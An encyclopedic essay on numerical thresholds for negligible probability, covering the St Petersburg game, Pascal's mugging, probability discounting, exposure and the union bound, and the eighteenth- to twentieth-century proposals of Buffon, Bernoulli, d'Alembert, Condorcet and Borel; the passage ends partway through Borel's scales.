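# Numerical thresholds for negligible probability: the values proposed and the reasons given for them

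## Why anyone would set a cutoff for small probabilities

A negligible probability is one so small that people act as if the event could not happen. Everyone ignores some risks in this way, mostly without thinking about it: nobody plans a picnic around the risk of a meteorite. Since the eighteenth century mathematicians, regulators, cryptographers and philosophers have tried to say exactly how small is small enough, and their answers run from one in ten thousand to one in 10^150. A number of this kind is a threshold, usually written ε (epsilon). Any possibility with a probability below ε counts as having probability zero. (Cryptographers also give the word "negligible" a separate, formal meaning.)

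The case for having a threshold starts from the standard rule for choosing under risk, which sometimes recommends things that hardly anyone would do.

### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains it with a choice between charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten lives in expectation. Under the rule, a donor should choose B, and plenty of people would agree. But the probability can keep shrinking as long as the number of lives grows to match. Charity Z has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people, which is also ten lives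 in expectation. A donor who follows the rule would therefore choose Z over A and let someone die, even though Z will almost certainly save nobody.

One argument for the rule appeals to the long run. Someone who takes the same gamble many times will very probably end up with an average gain close to its expected value. Over ten thousand choices like Charity B, the average would be around ten lives per choice. The argument doesn't support choosing Charity Z, because nobody will ever face that choice 10^26 times. In the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) goes further, arguing that long-run reasoning favours whichever policy will almost certainly turn out best, and that when nearly all the value depends on a tiny probability, that policy can be to disregard expected value.

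The best-known case of this kind is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in a letter of 1713. His version used a die, which Gabriel Cramer simplified to a coin in 1728. In the modern form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
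| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| n | 1/2^n | $2^n | $1 |

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so each adds one dollar to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, and by the expected value rule a player should pay any finite price for a single game. Yet the player has a 1/2 chance of winning no more than $2 and a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4 (*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

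Of every 1,024 games, about 1,023 end within ten tosses, and these games contribute ten dollars to the expected value. The rest comes from the one game in 1,024 that goes on longer.

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, both answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. That resolves the game as stated, but not versions where the prizes grow faster to compensate or are paid in something that keeps its worth, perhaps extra days of life. A more drastic answer is to put a ceiling on value itself, and the usual axioms behind the expected value rule imply one. But Kosonen notes that a ceiling makes it better to save some very large number of people for certain than to have an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, however much larger. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to adjust the probabilities instead of the values.

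### Pascal's mugging

The trouble with the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible outcomes, also arises in Pascal's mugging, which involves no infinity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom wrote the version with the clearest arithmetic in *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward in return. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day of life to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger can and will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). So the expected value of handing over the wallet is

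10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal, who is committed to maximizing expected value, hands it over.

Bostrom's Pascal replies to the mugger that bigger promises deserve less belief. He gives one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would come back with ten times the contents of the wallet, and a far smaller chance that he would come back with 2,000 times. This reply works only if belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and Yudkowsky doubts that it does. In his version, the stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a number of people so large that it needs special notation. A few extra symbols in that notation make the number unimaginably larger, but formal theories that judge a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description lower its probability only a little for those symbols. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would carry out the calculation literally.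 He thought people would laugh the mugger off, and wondered whether they do so by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities altogether.

### The threshold rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli had already suggested doing this on purpose. Cases with a very small probability, he wrote, should be "neglected and counted for nulls". Philosophers now call the rule probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after him. It has three steps:

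1. Choose a threshold ε and treat every probability below it as zero.
2. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to one again.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected value on the new probabilities.

"Discounting" a small probability here means treating it as zero, whereas economists who discount the future usually just give it less weight. Buffon applied this rule to the St Petersburg game in the eighteenth century. Among recent philosophers, Monton argues that rationality requires it, and Smith argues that rationality permits it.

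With an illustrative threshold of one in 1,000, the ninth toss of the St Petersburg game counts, since its probability is 1/512, but the tenth, at 1/1,024, does not. The first nine tosses contribute $9. Their probabilities add up to 511/512, so rescaling raises the figure to $9.02, which is the most a player should pay. A threshold of one in a million keeps nineteen tosses and gives a price of about $19. In general, the price in dollars is close to the number of tosses kept, which grows very slowly as the threshold ε shrinks. Even the highest and lowest thresholds proposed, one in ten thousand and one in 10^150, give prices of roughly $13 and $498.

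In the mugging, the 10^-16 probability that the mugger delivers is far below one in 1,000, so Pascal sets it to zero. Rescaling then makes it certain that the mugger will keep the wallet and deliver nothing. Handing over the wallet now has an expected value of minus one happy day, so Pascal keeps it. The choice of threshold matters more here than in the coin game, where making it a trillion times smaller adds only about $40 to the price. The same change can reverse the decision about the wallet, because Pascal hands it over if ε is 10^-16 or less.

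The rule must also specify whether it applies to single outcomes, states of the world, or the tails of a distribution (the very best and very worst results an act could have). The choice matters because, as Cibinel (2023) observes in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, some lotteries contain only small-probability outcomes, none of which it seems right to ignore.

### Why a number needs an exposure

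A threshold of "one in a million" is incomplete unless it states the exposure, which is the unit the probability applies to, such as one act, one day, one flight hour or one lifetime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in one year. The probability is about one in a million for a day and about one in three for a thousand years. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the decay is negligible to someone who watches the atom for a day but not to someone who watches it for a year, even though the atom behaves the same way in both cases.

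The arithmetic for moving between exposures is short. Suppose an event has probability ε on each of n independent trials. On any one trial it fails to happen with probability 1 − ε. Because the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the event fails to happen on all n trials with probability (1 − ε)^n. The probability that it happens at least once is whatever is left:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

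A simpler figure is often good enough. For any two events, the probability that at least one happens equals the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so it cannot exceed the sum. Adding further events one at a time gives the same result for n of them:

P(at least once) ≤ nε

This is the union bound. Unlike the exact formula, it holds whether or not the events are independent.

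The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of half a million independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, to show that it would make little sense to ignore many small risks at once. The union bound on the probability that at least one occurs is 500,000 × 0.000001 = 50%. The exact probability is 1 − 0.999999^500,000, or about 39%. Someone who applies a threshold of, say, one in 100,000 to each event separately therefore ignores all of them, despite the 39% chance that at least one occurs. The bound and the exact probability are nearly equal when nε is small. For 1,000 such events, both are very close to one in 1,000. Once n exceeds 1/ε, the bound is above 100% and is no longer useful.

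Exposure can also depend on how many people are involved. Kosonen describes someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person in the crowd has a negligible probability of being hit by the falling bullet, but the probability that it hits somebody is high. Suppose there are 50,000 people and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being hit. Since a single bullet will hit at most one of them, these chances add up to a 50% probability that somebody is hit. Under a threshold of one in 10,000, the risk is negligible if the threshold applies to each person separately, but not if it applies to the shot as a whole.

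The same thing can happen with benefits. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many separate defence systems each have a tiny probability of stopping it. If every operator ignores that probability, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although enough attempts would almost certainly have stopped it.

The union bound also implies that the total probability over n exposures stays below a limit if the probability on each exposure is below that limit divided by n. A life of about 82 years contains some 30,000 days, so a limit of one in ten thousand per lifetime allows a daily probability of one in 300 million. Someone who proposes the lifetime limit and someone who proposes the daily limit are therefore setting the same standard, even though their numbers differ by a factor of 30,000.

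### Chance and credence

The coin game and the mugging also differ in the kind of probability they involve. The coin's one-half and the radium atom's 0.0004 are chances, which belong to physical processes, and anyone can check them by tossing a coin many times or counting many decays. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a credence, or degree of belief, and he has no record of past dealings with magicians to base it on.

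Chance and credence can differ even for a coin. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the player does not know which, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but the player's credence in heads is 1/2. *Probability and Chance*, an encyclopedia article, explains that believing a hurricane has a high physical probability is different from being confident that it will come, so some principle has to lead from the first to the second. Expected value can be calculated from either chances or credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives one version of the formula for lotteries with known probabilities and another for acts that people assess by their own credences.

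The threshold rule can also use either kind of probability, but whether an outcome counts as negligible may depend on which kind is used. A fair coin has a chance of about one in a trillion of landing tails forty times in a row. Someone who is nearly sure that the coin is fair, but allows a one-in-a-million probability that it has two tails, should have a credence of about one in a million in forty tails. With a threshold of one in a billion, the run of tails is negligible if the rule uses the fair coin's chance, but not if it uses that person's credence.

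### Four kinds of reason for a number

None of this says what ε should be. The people who have proposed values have mostly relied on four kinds of reason.

Some writers start from risks that people already ignore. If sensible people give no thought to an everyday danger, its measured probability can serve as the threshold. The choice of danger also determines the exposure over which that probability is measured. The argument works only if people are right to ignore the danger.

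Another approach is to count the opportunities for the event. If there will only ever be 10^10 trials and the event has a probability of 10^-20 on each, then by the union bound the probability that it ever occurs is at most 10^-10. This approach requires a believable upper limit on the number of trials and a decision about how small the total probability has to be.

Cryptographers make a similar count, but they assume an attacker with limited resources. An attacker who can try 2^60 of 2^128 equally likely keys succeeds with probability 2^-68. The system's designer can lower this probability by using longer keys, but nobody can similarly lower the probabilities involving asteroids or radium.

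The remaining reason is that one's own reliability is limited. Someone who makes a mistake in one calculation in a million has little use for a calculated probability of 10^-20, because the chance that the calculation is wrong is so much larger. When Bostrom's Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, the mugger teases him that he must be very confident of his ability to tell a liar from an honest man.

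## Buffon's one in ten thousand and the replies to it in the eighteenth century

In 1777, Georges-Louis Leclerc, comte de Buffon, published an essay on what he called moral arithmetic in a supplement to his *Natural History*. He argued that people should treat any probability of one in ten thousand or less as zero. He took the number from the risk of dying within the next 24 hours, which sensible people already ignore. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*.

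The idea of a cutoff is older than Buffon's number, and he added a measurement to it. Earlier writers used the term moral certainty for a probability high enough to act on as if it were certain. Jacob Bernoulli discussed it in the fourth part of *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), which *Translations from James Bernoulli* gives in English. He thought magistrates should settle how much certainty is enough, and gave 99/100 and 999/1,000 as examples of figures they might choose. His nephew Nicolaus drew on moral certainty for his rule that very small chances should be neglected, which he put to Cramer in a letter of 1728. Buffon also corresponded with Cramer, and Hey and colleagues think he very likely knew of this rule.

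### Fear of death as the unit

Buffon held that certainty comes in degrees. He called the strongest kind people can have about nature physical certainty, which they acquire by seeing the same thing happen every time. He supposed that the sun had risen daily for 6,000 years, or about 2,190,000 times, and that each sunrise doubled the odds in favor of the next. The odds in favor of tomorrow's sunrise are then 2^2,189,999 to 1, a number with about 659,000 digits.

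Moral certainty is far weaker. It comes largely from analogy, meaning how well a report fits with what the hearer already knows. If a sensible man says that a woman in town has had a baby, Buffon believes him at once. If the man adds that the baby has two heads, Buffon believes him less. If he says it has six arms and eight legs, Buffon finds the story very hard to accept, though he says he still could not reject it entirely. He admits that it is difficult to say at what point in this series moral certainty begins.

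So Buffon looked for a standard in people's fears. He argued that the fear of death affects people more than any other fear. If a probability of death is too small to frighten a sensible person, the same probability of losing money should not trouble that person either. He applied the same reasoning to hopes, which he took to be the negative of fears. He then needed only a probability of death that people in fact disregard.

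Buffon took his threshold from his mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the day, or a probability of death of one in 10,190. A man of that age has his full powers of reason and plenty of experience, but if he is well, he does not fear dying before tomorrow. Buffon concluded that any probability this small is zero for practical purposes, and he rounded the figure to one in ten thousand.

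If all of this is right, it shows only that a chance of one in 10,190 is small enough to ignore. Buffon treated this lower bound as the threshold itself, but he never looked for the point at which men of 56 begin to worry, so a larger chance, such as one in 5,000, might also be small enough to ignore.

The 24 hours also do a lot of work. If the daily risk stays constant, the probability that the same man dies within a year is

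1 − (1 − 1/10,190)^365 ≈ 3.5%

or about one in 28. Over a week it is about one in 1,456. All three figures describe one man with one state of health. Had Buffon asked whether men of 56 fear dying this week, and found them just as calm, he would have announced a threshold seven times higher. He gave no reason for preferring the day, although it is at least a natural unit for someone getting up in the morning.

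Buffon's threshold also depends on mortality rates, although better medicine and sanitation have presumably not changed which chances, such as that of winning a lottery, are too small to matter. In most rich countries today, a man of 56 has a yearly risk of death of roughly 1% or less, so his daily risk is about one in 36,500 or lower. Men now reach Buffon's 3.5% a year only in their mid-seventies. Applying his method today would therefore mean either making the threshold three or four times smaller or basing it on a man some twenty years older. Basing it on a twenty-year-old, whose yearly risk is around one in a thousand or less, would give a threshold of about one in 365,000.

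### Lottery tickets and repeated observations

Buffon illustrated his threshold with a lottery of one prize and ten thousand blanks. He argued that a man who buys one ticket has no more reason to hope for the prize than to fear dying that day, so his hope should be zero. If the man insisted on hoping and bought a ticket in such a lottery every day, Buffon proposed to cure him by offering him an even bet that he would die before he won.

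On any day, a man of 56 has one chance in 10,001 of winning and one in 10,190 of dying, so if his risk of death stayed constant he would be very slightly more likely to win first. Because that risk rises with age, Buffon would be right to bet that the man dies first. But the man still has a fair chance of winning in his lifetime, and his hope is not negligible. The example counts against the rule because Buffon treated each day's chance as zero and then reasoned about a whole life of such days.

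Buffon also used one in ten thousand to decide how often a scientist must repeat an observation. He assumed that when an effect has an unknown but constant cause, each occurrence doubles the odds of the next, as with the sun's rising. After thirteen occurrences, the odds of a fourteenth are 2^13, or 8,192, to 1. After fourteen, the odds of a fifteenth are 16,384 to 1, which exceeds 10,000 to 1. By this reasoning, thirteen or fourteen experiments that all agree give moral certainty.

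The doubling is arbitrary. It treats a run of agreeing experiments like a run of heads from a fair coin, which is a strange model for a constant cause. The formula that Condorcet later used for such cases assumes that every value of the unknown probability is equally likely beforehand, and it gives odds of n + 1 to 1 after n successes without a failure. Fourteen successes then give odds of only 15 to 1, and the scientist needs 9,999 to reach 10,000 to 1. Condorcet's assumption is also arbitrary, but the gap between 14 and 9,999 shows how much the number of experiments needed to reach the threshold depends on the formula used.

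Buffon did see that the doubling cannot apply to games of chance. If a card has won three times in a row, he wrote, it is no less likely to win a fourth time, because nothing connects one deal with the next. (D'Alembert disagreed with him about this.)

### Five écus for the St Petersburg game

The prizes in Buffon's St Petersburg game started at one écu, a French coin, instead of two dollars, so each possible throw added half an écu to the expected value. He thought no man of common sense would pay even ten écus to play.

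A threshold of one in ten thousand keeps thirteen throws, so the price is about $13 in the dollar version and 6.5 écus in the écu version. That is sensible enough, but Buffon wanted a price of five écus, partly because of an experiment.

Buffon had a child toss a coin until 2,048 games were complete. Hey and colleagues believe this was the first statistical experiment on record. The games paid a total of 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 per game.

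| Prize in écus | Games in the experiment | Games to expect out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,061 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 494 | 512 |
| 4 | 232 | 256 |
| 8 | 137 | 128 |
| 16 | 56 | 64 |
| 32 | 29 | 32 |
| 64 | 25 | 16 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 or more | 0 | 4 |

(The English translation has 1,060 in the first row, but the totals only come out right with 1,061.)

The match is good except in the last row. On average, four of the 2,048 games should run past the ninth throw, but none did, which has a probability of only about 2%. A single game paying 2,048 écus would have raised the average by a whole écu. The child's tosses therefore included none of the rare, high-paying games whose value was in dispute, so the average of 4.91 is little evidence of whether it is right to ignore them.

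Buffon knew that the average winnings per game depend on how many games one plays. He calculated that 2^k games would give an average of about k/2 écus: four for 256 games, five for 1,024, five and a half for 2,048 and ten for 1,048,576. But he argued that nobody could play a million games. At two minutes a game and six hours a day, he estimated that this would take more than 13 years (the correct figure is nearly 16). He considered five écus a fair middle value between playing once and playing as often as a person could. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the number of games a person can play and doesn't depend on the fear of death.

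To make the threshold agree with the experiment, Buffon added a second one of one in a thousand for anything less serious than death. He now wrote that the fear of death is so much stronger than other fears and hopes that, for these lesser matters, a probability of one in a thousand is already almost zero. He added that the weakest man could calmly draw lots with one ticket of death among ten thousand tickets of life, and a strong man with one among a thousand. The tenth throw of the game has a probability of 1/1,024, so Buffon stopped there and got ten halves, or five écus. Strictly, a threshold of one in a thousand excludes the tenth throw, which leaves nine throws, as in the dollar game, and a price of 4.5 écus.

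He had also reached five écus by the route that Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli took, the falling value of extra money. Buffon estimated that doubling a sum multiplies its real worth by 9/5 instead of 2. He chose 9/5 because it makes the whole infinite game worth exactly five écus:

1/2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5

He then presented the cutoff at the tenth throw as support for this estimate. But he had said that the paradox has two causes, the neglect of small probabilities and the falling value of money, and someone who believes in both should apply both. Ten throws with the prizes reduced in this way are worth about 3.26 écus. Either correction alone lowers the price to five écus, which makes the other unnecessary.

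### Whose death, and why nobody worries

Daniel Bernoulli had read a version of Buffon's argument well before Buffon printed it. He wrote to Buffon about it from Basel in March 1762, and Buffon put the letter in a footnote. Bernoulli approved of the method but objected that a mortality table includes people who are already ill, who are certainly not free of the fear of dying today. Healthy people are the ones who don't have this fear, and their risk is lower, so he thought the principle implied a threshold of one in 100,000.

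Buffon replied that the odds for a strong and healthy man might be a little more than ten thousand to one, but that there was hardly any need to go as far as a hundred thousand. Bernoulli seems closer to the truth. His figure of a hundred thousand is about right if nine in ten of the men who die on a given day were already ill that morning. That is easy to believe, since few illnesses kill within hours. Buffon's "little more" would be right only if most of these men got up feeling well.

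Buffon also said that the difference, though large, did not affect his main conclusions. That is true for the coin game, where Bernoulli's threshold of one in 100,000 keeps sixteen throws and gives a price of eight écus instead of 6.5. But the difference matters in a lottery with one prize among 50,000 tickets, where a ticket is worth nothing under Buffon's threshold, whatever the prize, and its full expected value under Bernoulli's.

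Buffon raised the other objections in the essay himself. One is that people sometimes act as if they might die today. A man who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note of it the same day, so that his heirs will know whose money it is. Buffon answered that the man does this out of honesty and for his friend's peace of mind, not out of fear of death.

The man may well feel this way, but his friend's peace of mind depends on the note only because the man might die before he writes it. If the probability of that were zero, the friend could sleep as well without a note. The expected value rule explains the habit. Suppose the deposit equals a year of the man's earnings and he works 3,000 hours a year. One night's delay then carries an expected loss of 3,000/10,190 hours of work, or about 18 minutes, while writing the note takes two minutes. People seem to attend to the risk of sudden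 death only when they can easily do something about it.

Buffon also considered the objection that people flatter themselves, and so feel hope more easily than fear at the same probability. Feelings would then be a poor measure of how much a probability matters. He replied that he was measuring the reasons for the feelings, and that a wise man judges both hope and fear by the probability alone. The reply is fair, except that his own threshold rests on a feeling, since he inferred that one in 10,190 is negligible from the fact that men of 56 are not afraid.

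In *Absent (Calculus of probabilities)*, an addition to the *Encyclopédie méthodique*, Denis Diderot applied Buffon's rule to the question of when a court may presume that a missing man is dead and pass on his property. He wanted the greatest moral certainty available, and he followed Buffon in defining it. He supposed ten thousand men of the same age and health, one of whom must die today, and raised the number to twenty thousand in case ten thousand was not enough to free each of them from fear. The court may then presume the missing man dead when no more than one in twenty thousand such men would still be alive. For someone who disappeared in middle age, this probably means waiting until about his hundredth birthday.

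Diderot's caution makes sense, because a mistake would take the property of a living man. But he doubled Buffon's number in passing, without any new fact about mortality, in case ten thousand was too few. He also assumed that there is some number of men large enough that nobody minds that one of them is certain to die.

In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), the historian Edward Gibbon accepted Buffon's fact that people disregard the possibility of dying today, but rejected the use Buffon made of it, writing that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked his readers whether they would be perfectly at ease if a public lottery were held to choose a victim for immediate death and their own names were on one of the ten thousand tickets.

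Buffon had said that even the weakest man would be calm about the lottery, while Gibbon guessed that people would not be. Neither tested this, but Gibbon's guess is surely more believable. If he is right, people are calm about a probability when they don't think about it and frightened by the same probability when they do, so Buffon can't treat their calm as a mature man's considered judgment. A defender of Buffon could still say that the calm is correct and the fear a mistake, but would need a reason other than the calm itself, and Buffon gave none.

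### D'Alembert on what never happens

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert published a cutoff before Buffon did, and reached it without mortality tables. In *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1761), he supposed that Pierre will win 2^100 écus if a coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss, and nothing otherwise. By the expected value rule, the bet is worth one écu. D'Alembert thought Pierre should not pay that écu, because he would certainly lose it, even though the loss is not strictly necessary.

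He based this on a distinction between two kinds of possibility. An event is metaphysically possible if nothing in it is absurd, but physically possible only if it is also not too extraordinary for the ordinary course of nature. He considered throwing two sixes with a pair of dice a hundred times in a row metaphysically possible but physically impossible, because it has never happened and never will. Its probability is about 2 × 10^-156. A hundred heads in a row, which he also ruled out, has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31.

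Buffon made a claim about what ought to affect a sensible person and did not dispute how chances are calculated. D'Alembert thought the calculation was faulty, because he disagreed with it about which events occur. He thought that tails becomes more likely after three heads in a row, and that long runs are less possible than mixed sequences of the same length.

One of d'Alembert's own examples shows the flaw in his argument. He imagined 2^100 players who each toss a coin a hundred times, and declared that none of them would get all heads or all tails. On the ordinary theory, each player has two chances in 2^100 of doing so. On average two players would succeed, and the probability that at least one would is about 86%. Nobody will ever assemble 2^100 players, which is more than 10^30 people. D'Alembert was right that no one will ever see a hundred heads in a row from a fair coin, but the small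 number of attempts explains this without any tendency in nature against repetition.

D'Alembert returned to the subject in *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1767). If a coin falls the same way ten times running, he wrote, the losing player will insist that someone has tampered with it. If printed letters on a table spell *Constantinopolitanensibus*, nobody will believe they fell that way by accident, although any particular jumble of the same letters is mathematically just as likely. He concluded that people tacitly regard the orderly arrangement as less possible.

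A simpler explanation is that a jumble has no obvious cause other than chance, whereas a long run of heads may come from a trick coin and a Latin word from a typesetter. The observer compares explanations and rejects chance only when another is better. Each particular mixed sequence of a hundred tosses is as improbable as a hundred heads, but there are far more mixed sequences, and about 96% of all sequences contain between 40 and 60 heads. Anyone who ruled out each sequence with a probability of 8 × 10^-31 would have to rule out all of them, even though one is bound to happen.

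In 1780 D'Alembert still argued from experience that an event never happens a great many times in sequence, and that the calculation should allow for this. He drew a comparison with annuities. It is mathematically possible for a hundred people born together all to reach old age, but those who price annuities rely on the observation that they do not. Annuity tables, however, depart from equal chances because people have counted the deaths. When Buffon had a child toss a coin through 2,048 games, the counts for the shorter runs were close to what the ordinary theory predicts.

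D'Alembert was much better at questioning thresholds than at defending one. In the 1761 essay he asked where the probabilities equivalent to zero begin. If they begin at one in 1,000, he asked, how can one in 999 keep its whole value when one in 1,000 has none? If the probabilities just above the cutoff are reduced too, he wanted to know by what law and how far up. Stopping the reduction at any point would need a reason, and if it never stops, even a probability of one in four needs correcting. In the later essay he asked how twenty heads in a row can be impossible if nineteen are possible.

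The only reasonable answer he found was that the probability of a run falls gradually below its calculated value as the run gets longer, until it is zero or practically zero for very long runs. He did not know the law of this decline and doubted that anyone could supply it. He also declined to say how many heads in a row can occur in nature. Émile Borel was bolder in the twentieth century and proposed separate thresholds for negligible probability on the human, terrestrial and cosmic scales.

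### Condorcet's difference between two risks

The marquis de Condorcet, the mathematician who became secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, objected to Buffon's estimate on several grounds and proposed another in 1785, in his book on the probability that a majority vote is correct. He too started from mortality tables, but he counted only sudden deaths and took a week as the exposure. For a person of 37 he put the risk at 1/(52 × 580), meaning one in 580 a year spread over 52 weeks. For a person of 47 it was 1/(52 × 480). Hardly anyone of 47 lives as though he were in more danger of sudden death than he was at 37, so Condorcet took it that people disregard the difference:

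1/(52 × 480) − 1/(52 × 580) = 1/24,960 − 1/30,160 = 1/144,768

This, he suggested, is a risk to one's own life that a person treats as equal to zero.

Using a difference in risk avoids part of the problem with Buffon's method. Condorcet had to claim only that people do not change their behaviour when the risk rises by this much, not that anyone is indifferent to dying suddenly. The man with the deposit does not contradict this claim, since he would write his note whether he was 37 or 47.

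But a person can ignore a small increase in a risk without ignoring a separate risk of that size. A shopper who doesn't notice an extra franc on a bill of a hundred would notice a charge of one franc for something that had been free. Small increases also add up. If the step from 37 to 47 doesn't matter, and neither do the steps after it, a man could reach a very dangerous age without any increase that deserved his attention.

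Buffon's and Condorcet's numbers differ by a factor of about 14, but the gap is wider when they are compared over the same period, because Buffon's covers a day and Condorcet's covers a week.

| | Per day | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,190 | 1 in 1,456 | 1 in 28 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 274 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 1,013,000 | 1 in 144,768 | 1 in 2,784 |

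Condorcet's threshold is about a hundred times stricter than Buffon's when both are measured over the same period. Both men based their thresholds on mortality tables and the ordinary behaviour of people in middle life. Bernoulli accepted Buffon's principle entirely but chose a threshold between theirs.

Condorcet thought that the risk a person may properly neglect depends on what is at stake, so he did not want a single threshold for every case. He treated separately the passing of a new law, a dispute over property and the conviction of a person accused of a capital crime. He doubted that any threshold would be acceptable for capital convictions. However reliable each verdict is, a long enough series of verdicts makes it likely that some innocent person will die, and he gave this as a ground for abolishing the death penalty. If each verdict had an error probability of one in 144,768, the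 probability of at least one wrongful execution would be about 50% after a hundred thousand verdicts.

He also proposed to derive thresholds from the practice of successful insurers. *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published in 1805 after his death, includes an article on how to compare the risks that a person may prudently run in the hope of a gain. Insurers are in one way a much better model than a healthy man of 56, because they accept risks after thinking about them. Those who accept too much risk also tend to go bankrupt, which provides a test of their judgment. But looking only at the successful ones makes risks seem safer than they are. If ten firms each accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin, about nine will probably survive. Insurers' experience also shows only how much risk of bankruptcy a business can bear for the sake of profit, which may not tell a court or a traveller very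 much.

*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, a later actuarial treatise, reports that Buffon chose one fraction and that Condorcet, estimating in a different manner, "of course obtained a very different result". It calls any such fraction obviously arbitrary, but allows that each person might usefully work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard. He could then compare that risk with a calculated probability, which would otherwise be just a number to him. Such a threshold can help someone understand his own habits, but it gives him no argument against a less cautious person who disregards risks of one in a hundred.

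## Borel's human, terrestrial and cosmic scales, 1930 to 1950

D'Alembert had asked how small a probability must be to count as zero. The French mathematician Émile Borel (1871–1956) thought the answer depends on the scale. In 1939 he put the limit at 10^-6 on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale, as Shafer and Vovk report in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003).

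Borel wanted probability theory to yield predictions, whereas Buffon had wanted to know which hopes and fears a sensible person should take seriously. Borel relied on what later writers called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot: probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out very improbable events specified in advance. For example, the probability that a fair coin tossed a million times will land heads less than 49.5% or more than 50.5% of the time is about 1.5 × 10^-23. If we treat that probability as zero, we can predict before the tosses that the share of heads will fall between those limits, and the tosses can confirm or refute the prediction.

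The biologist Félix Le Dantec, an old classmate of Borel's, had attacked probability theory on this point. In 1907 he wrote that the probability of a single toss has no meaning, and he held that chance obeys no law. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) shows that Borel was still answering him more than forty years later. In 1914 Borel said the aim of the theory was to predict, with a certainty that is absolute by human standards, events whose probability nobody can distinguish from certainty.

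That aim requires a number, but Borel (1929), in *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes*, still gave only examples. One, from the physicist James Jeans, was water on a fire turning to ice instead of boiling, which the laws of physics do not strictly rule out. Borel compared this to millions of monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random and reproducing every book in every library in the world. He granted that neither event is absolutely impossible, but held that people must act as if both were.

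### Paris traffic and the human scale

In *Probabilities and Life* (1943), Borel explained that science requires a stricter standard of certainty than everyday life does. He took his everyday standard from road accidents. Before the Second World War, traffic killed about one Parisian in a million, and Borel inferred that such a probability is negligible for an individual. This account of his argument is John Stockwell's, as reproduced in *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins* (2014), a creationist blog post.

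The rate must be daily. Paris had nearly three million inhabitants, so a yearly risk of one in a million would have meant about three deaths a year, far too few for a large city full of cars. As a daily risk, Borel's number is about a hundredth of Buffon's and almost exactly equal to Condorcet's weekly figure converted to a daily one.

Traffic is a better example than the sudden death of a healthy man of 56. Parisians knew about road accidents and could avoid most of the danger by staying at home, so Gibbon's complaint that people are calm only because they don't think has less force here. But a Parisian can go out without treating the risk as zero. If he has forty years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them shortens his expected life by 21 minutes, and a day at work or with friends is easily worth that. He also looks before he steps off the kerb,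 which would be pointless if the probability of an accident were zero. The example is good evidence that people accept a risk of this size, but much weaker evidence that they ignore it.

### Dividing by the population of the earth

A city cannot ignore everything that each of its inhabitants may ignore. At one in a million per day, Paris could expect about three traffic deaths every day, and anyone running its hospitals would have to plan for them. Borel therefore made the threshold smaller when more people are exposed. He took the population of the world as roughly a billion and divided:

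10^-6 / 10^9 = 10^-15

The union bound explains the step. If each of 10^9 people faces an event with a probability of 10^-15, the probability that it happens to anyone is at most 10^-6. For any group of N people, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10^-6/N per person.

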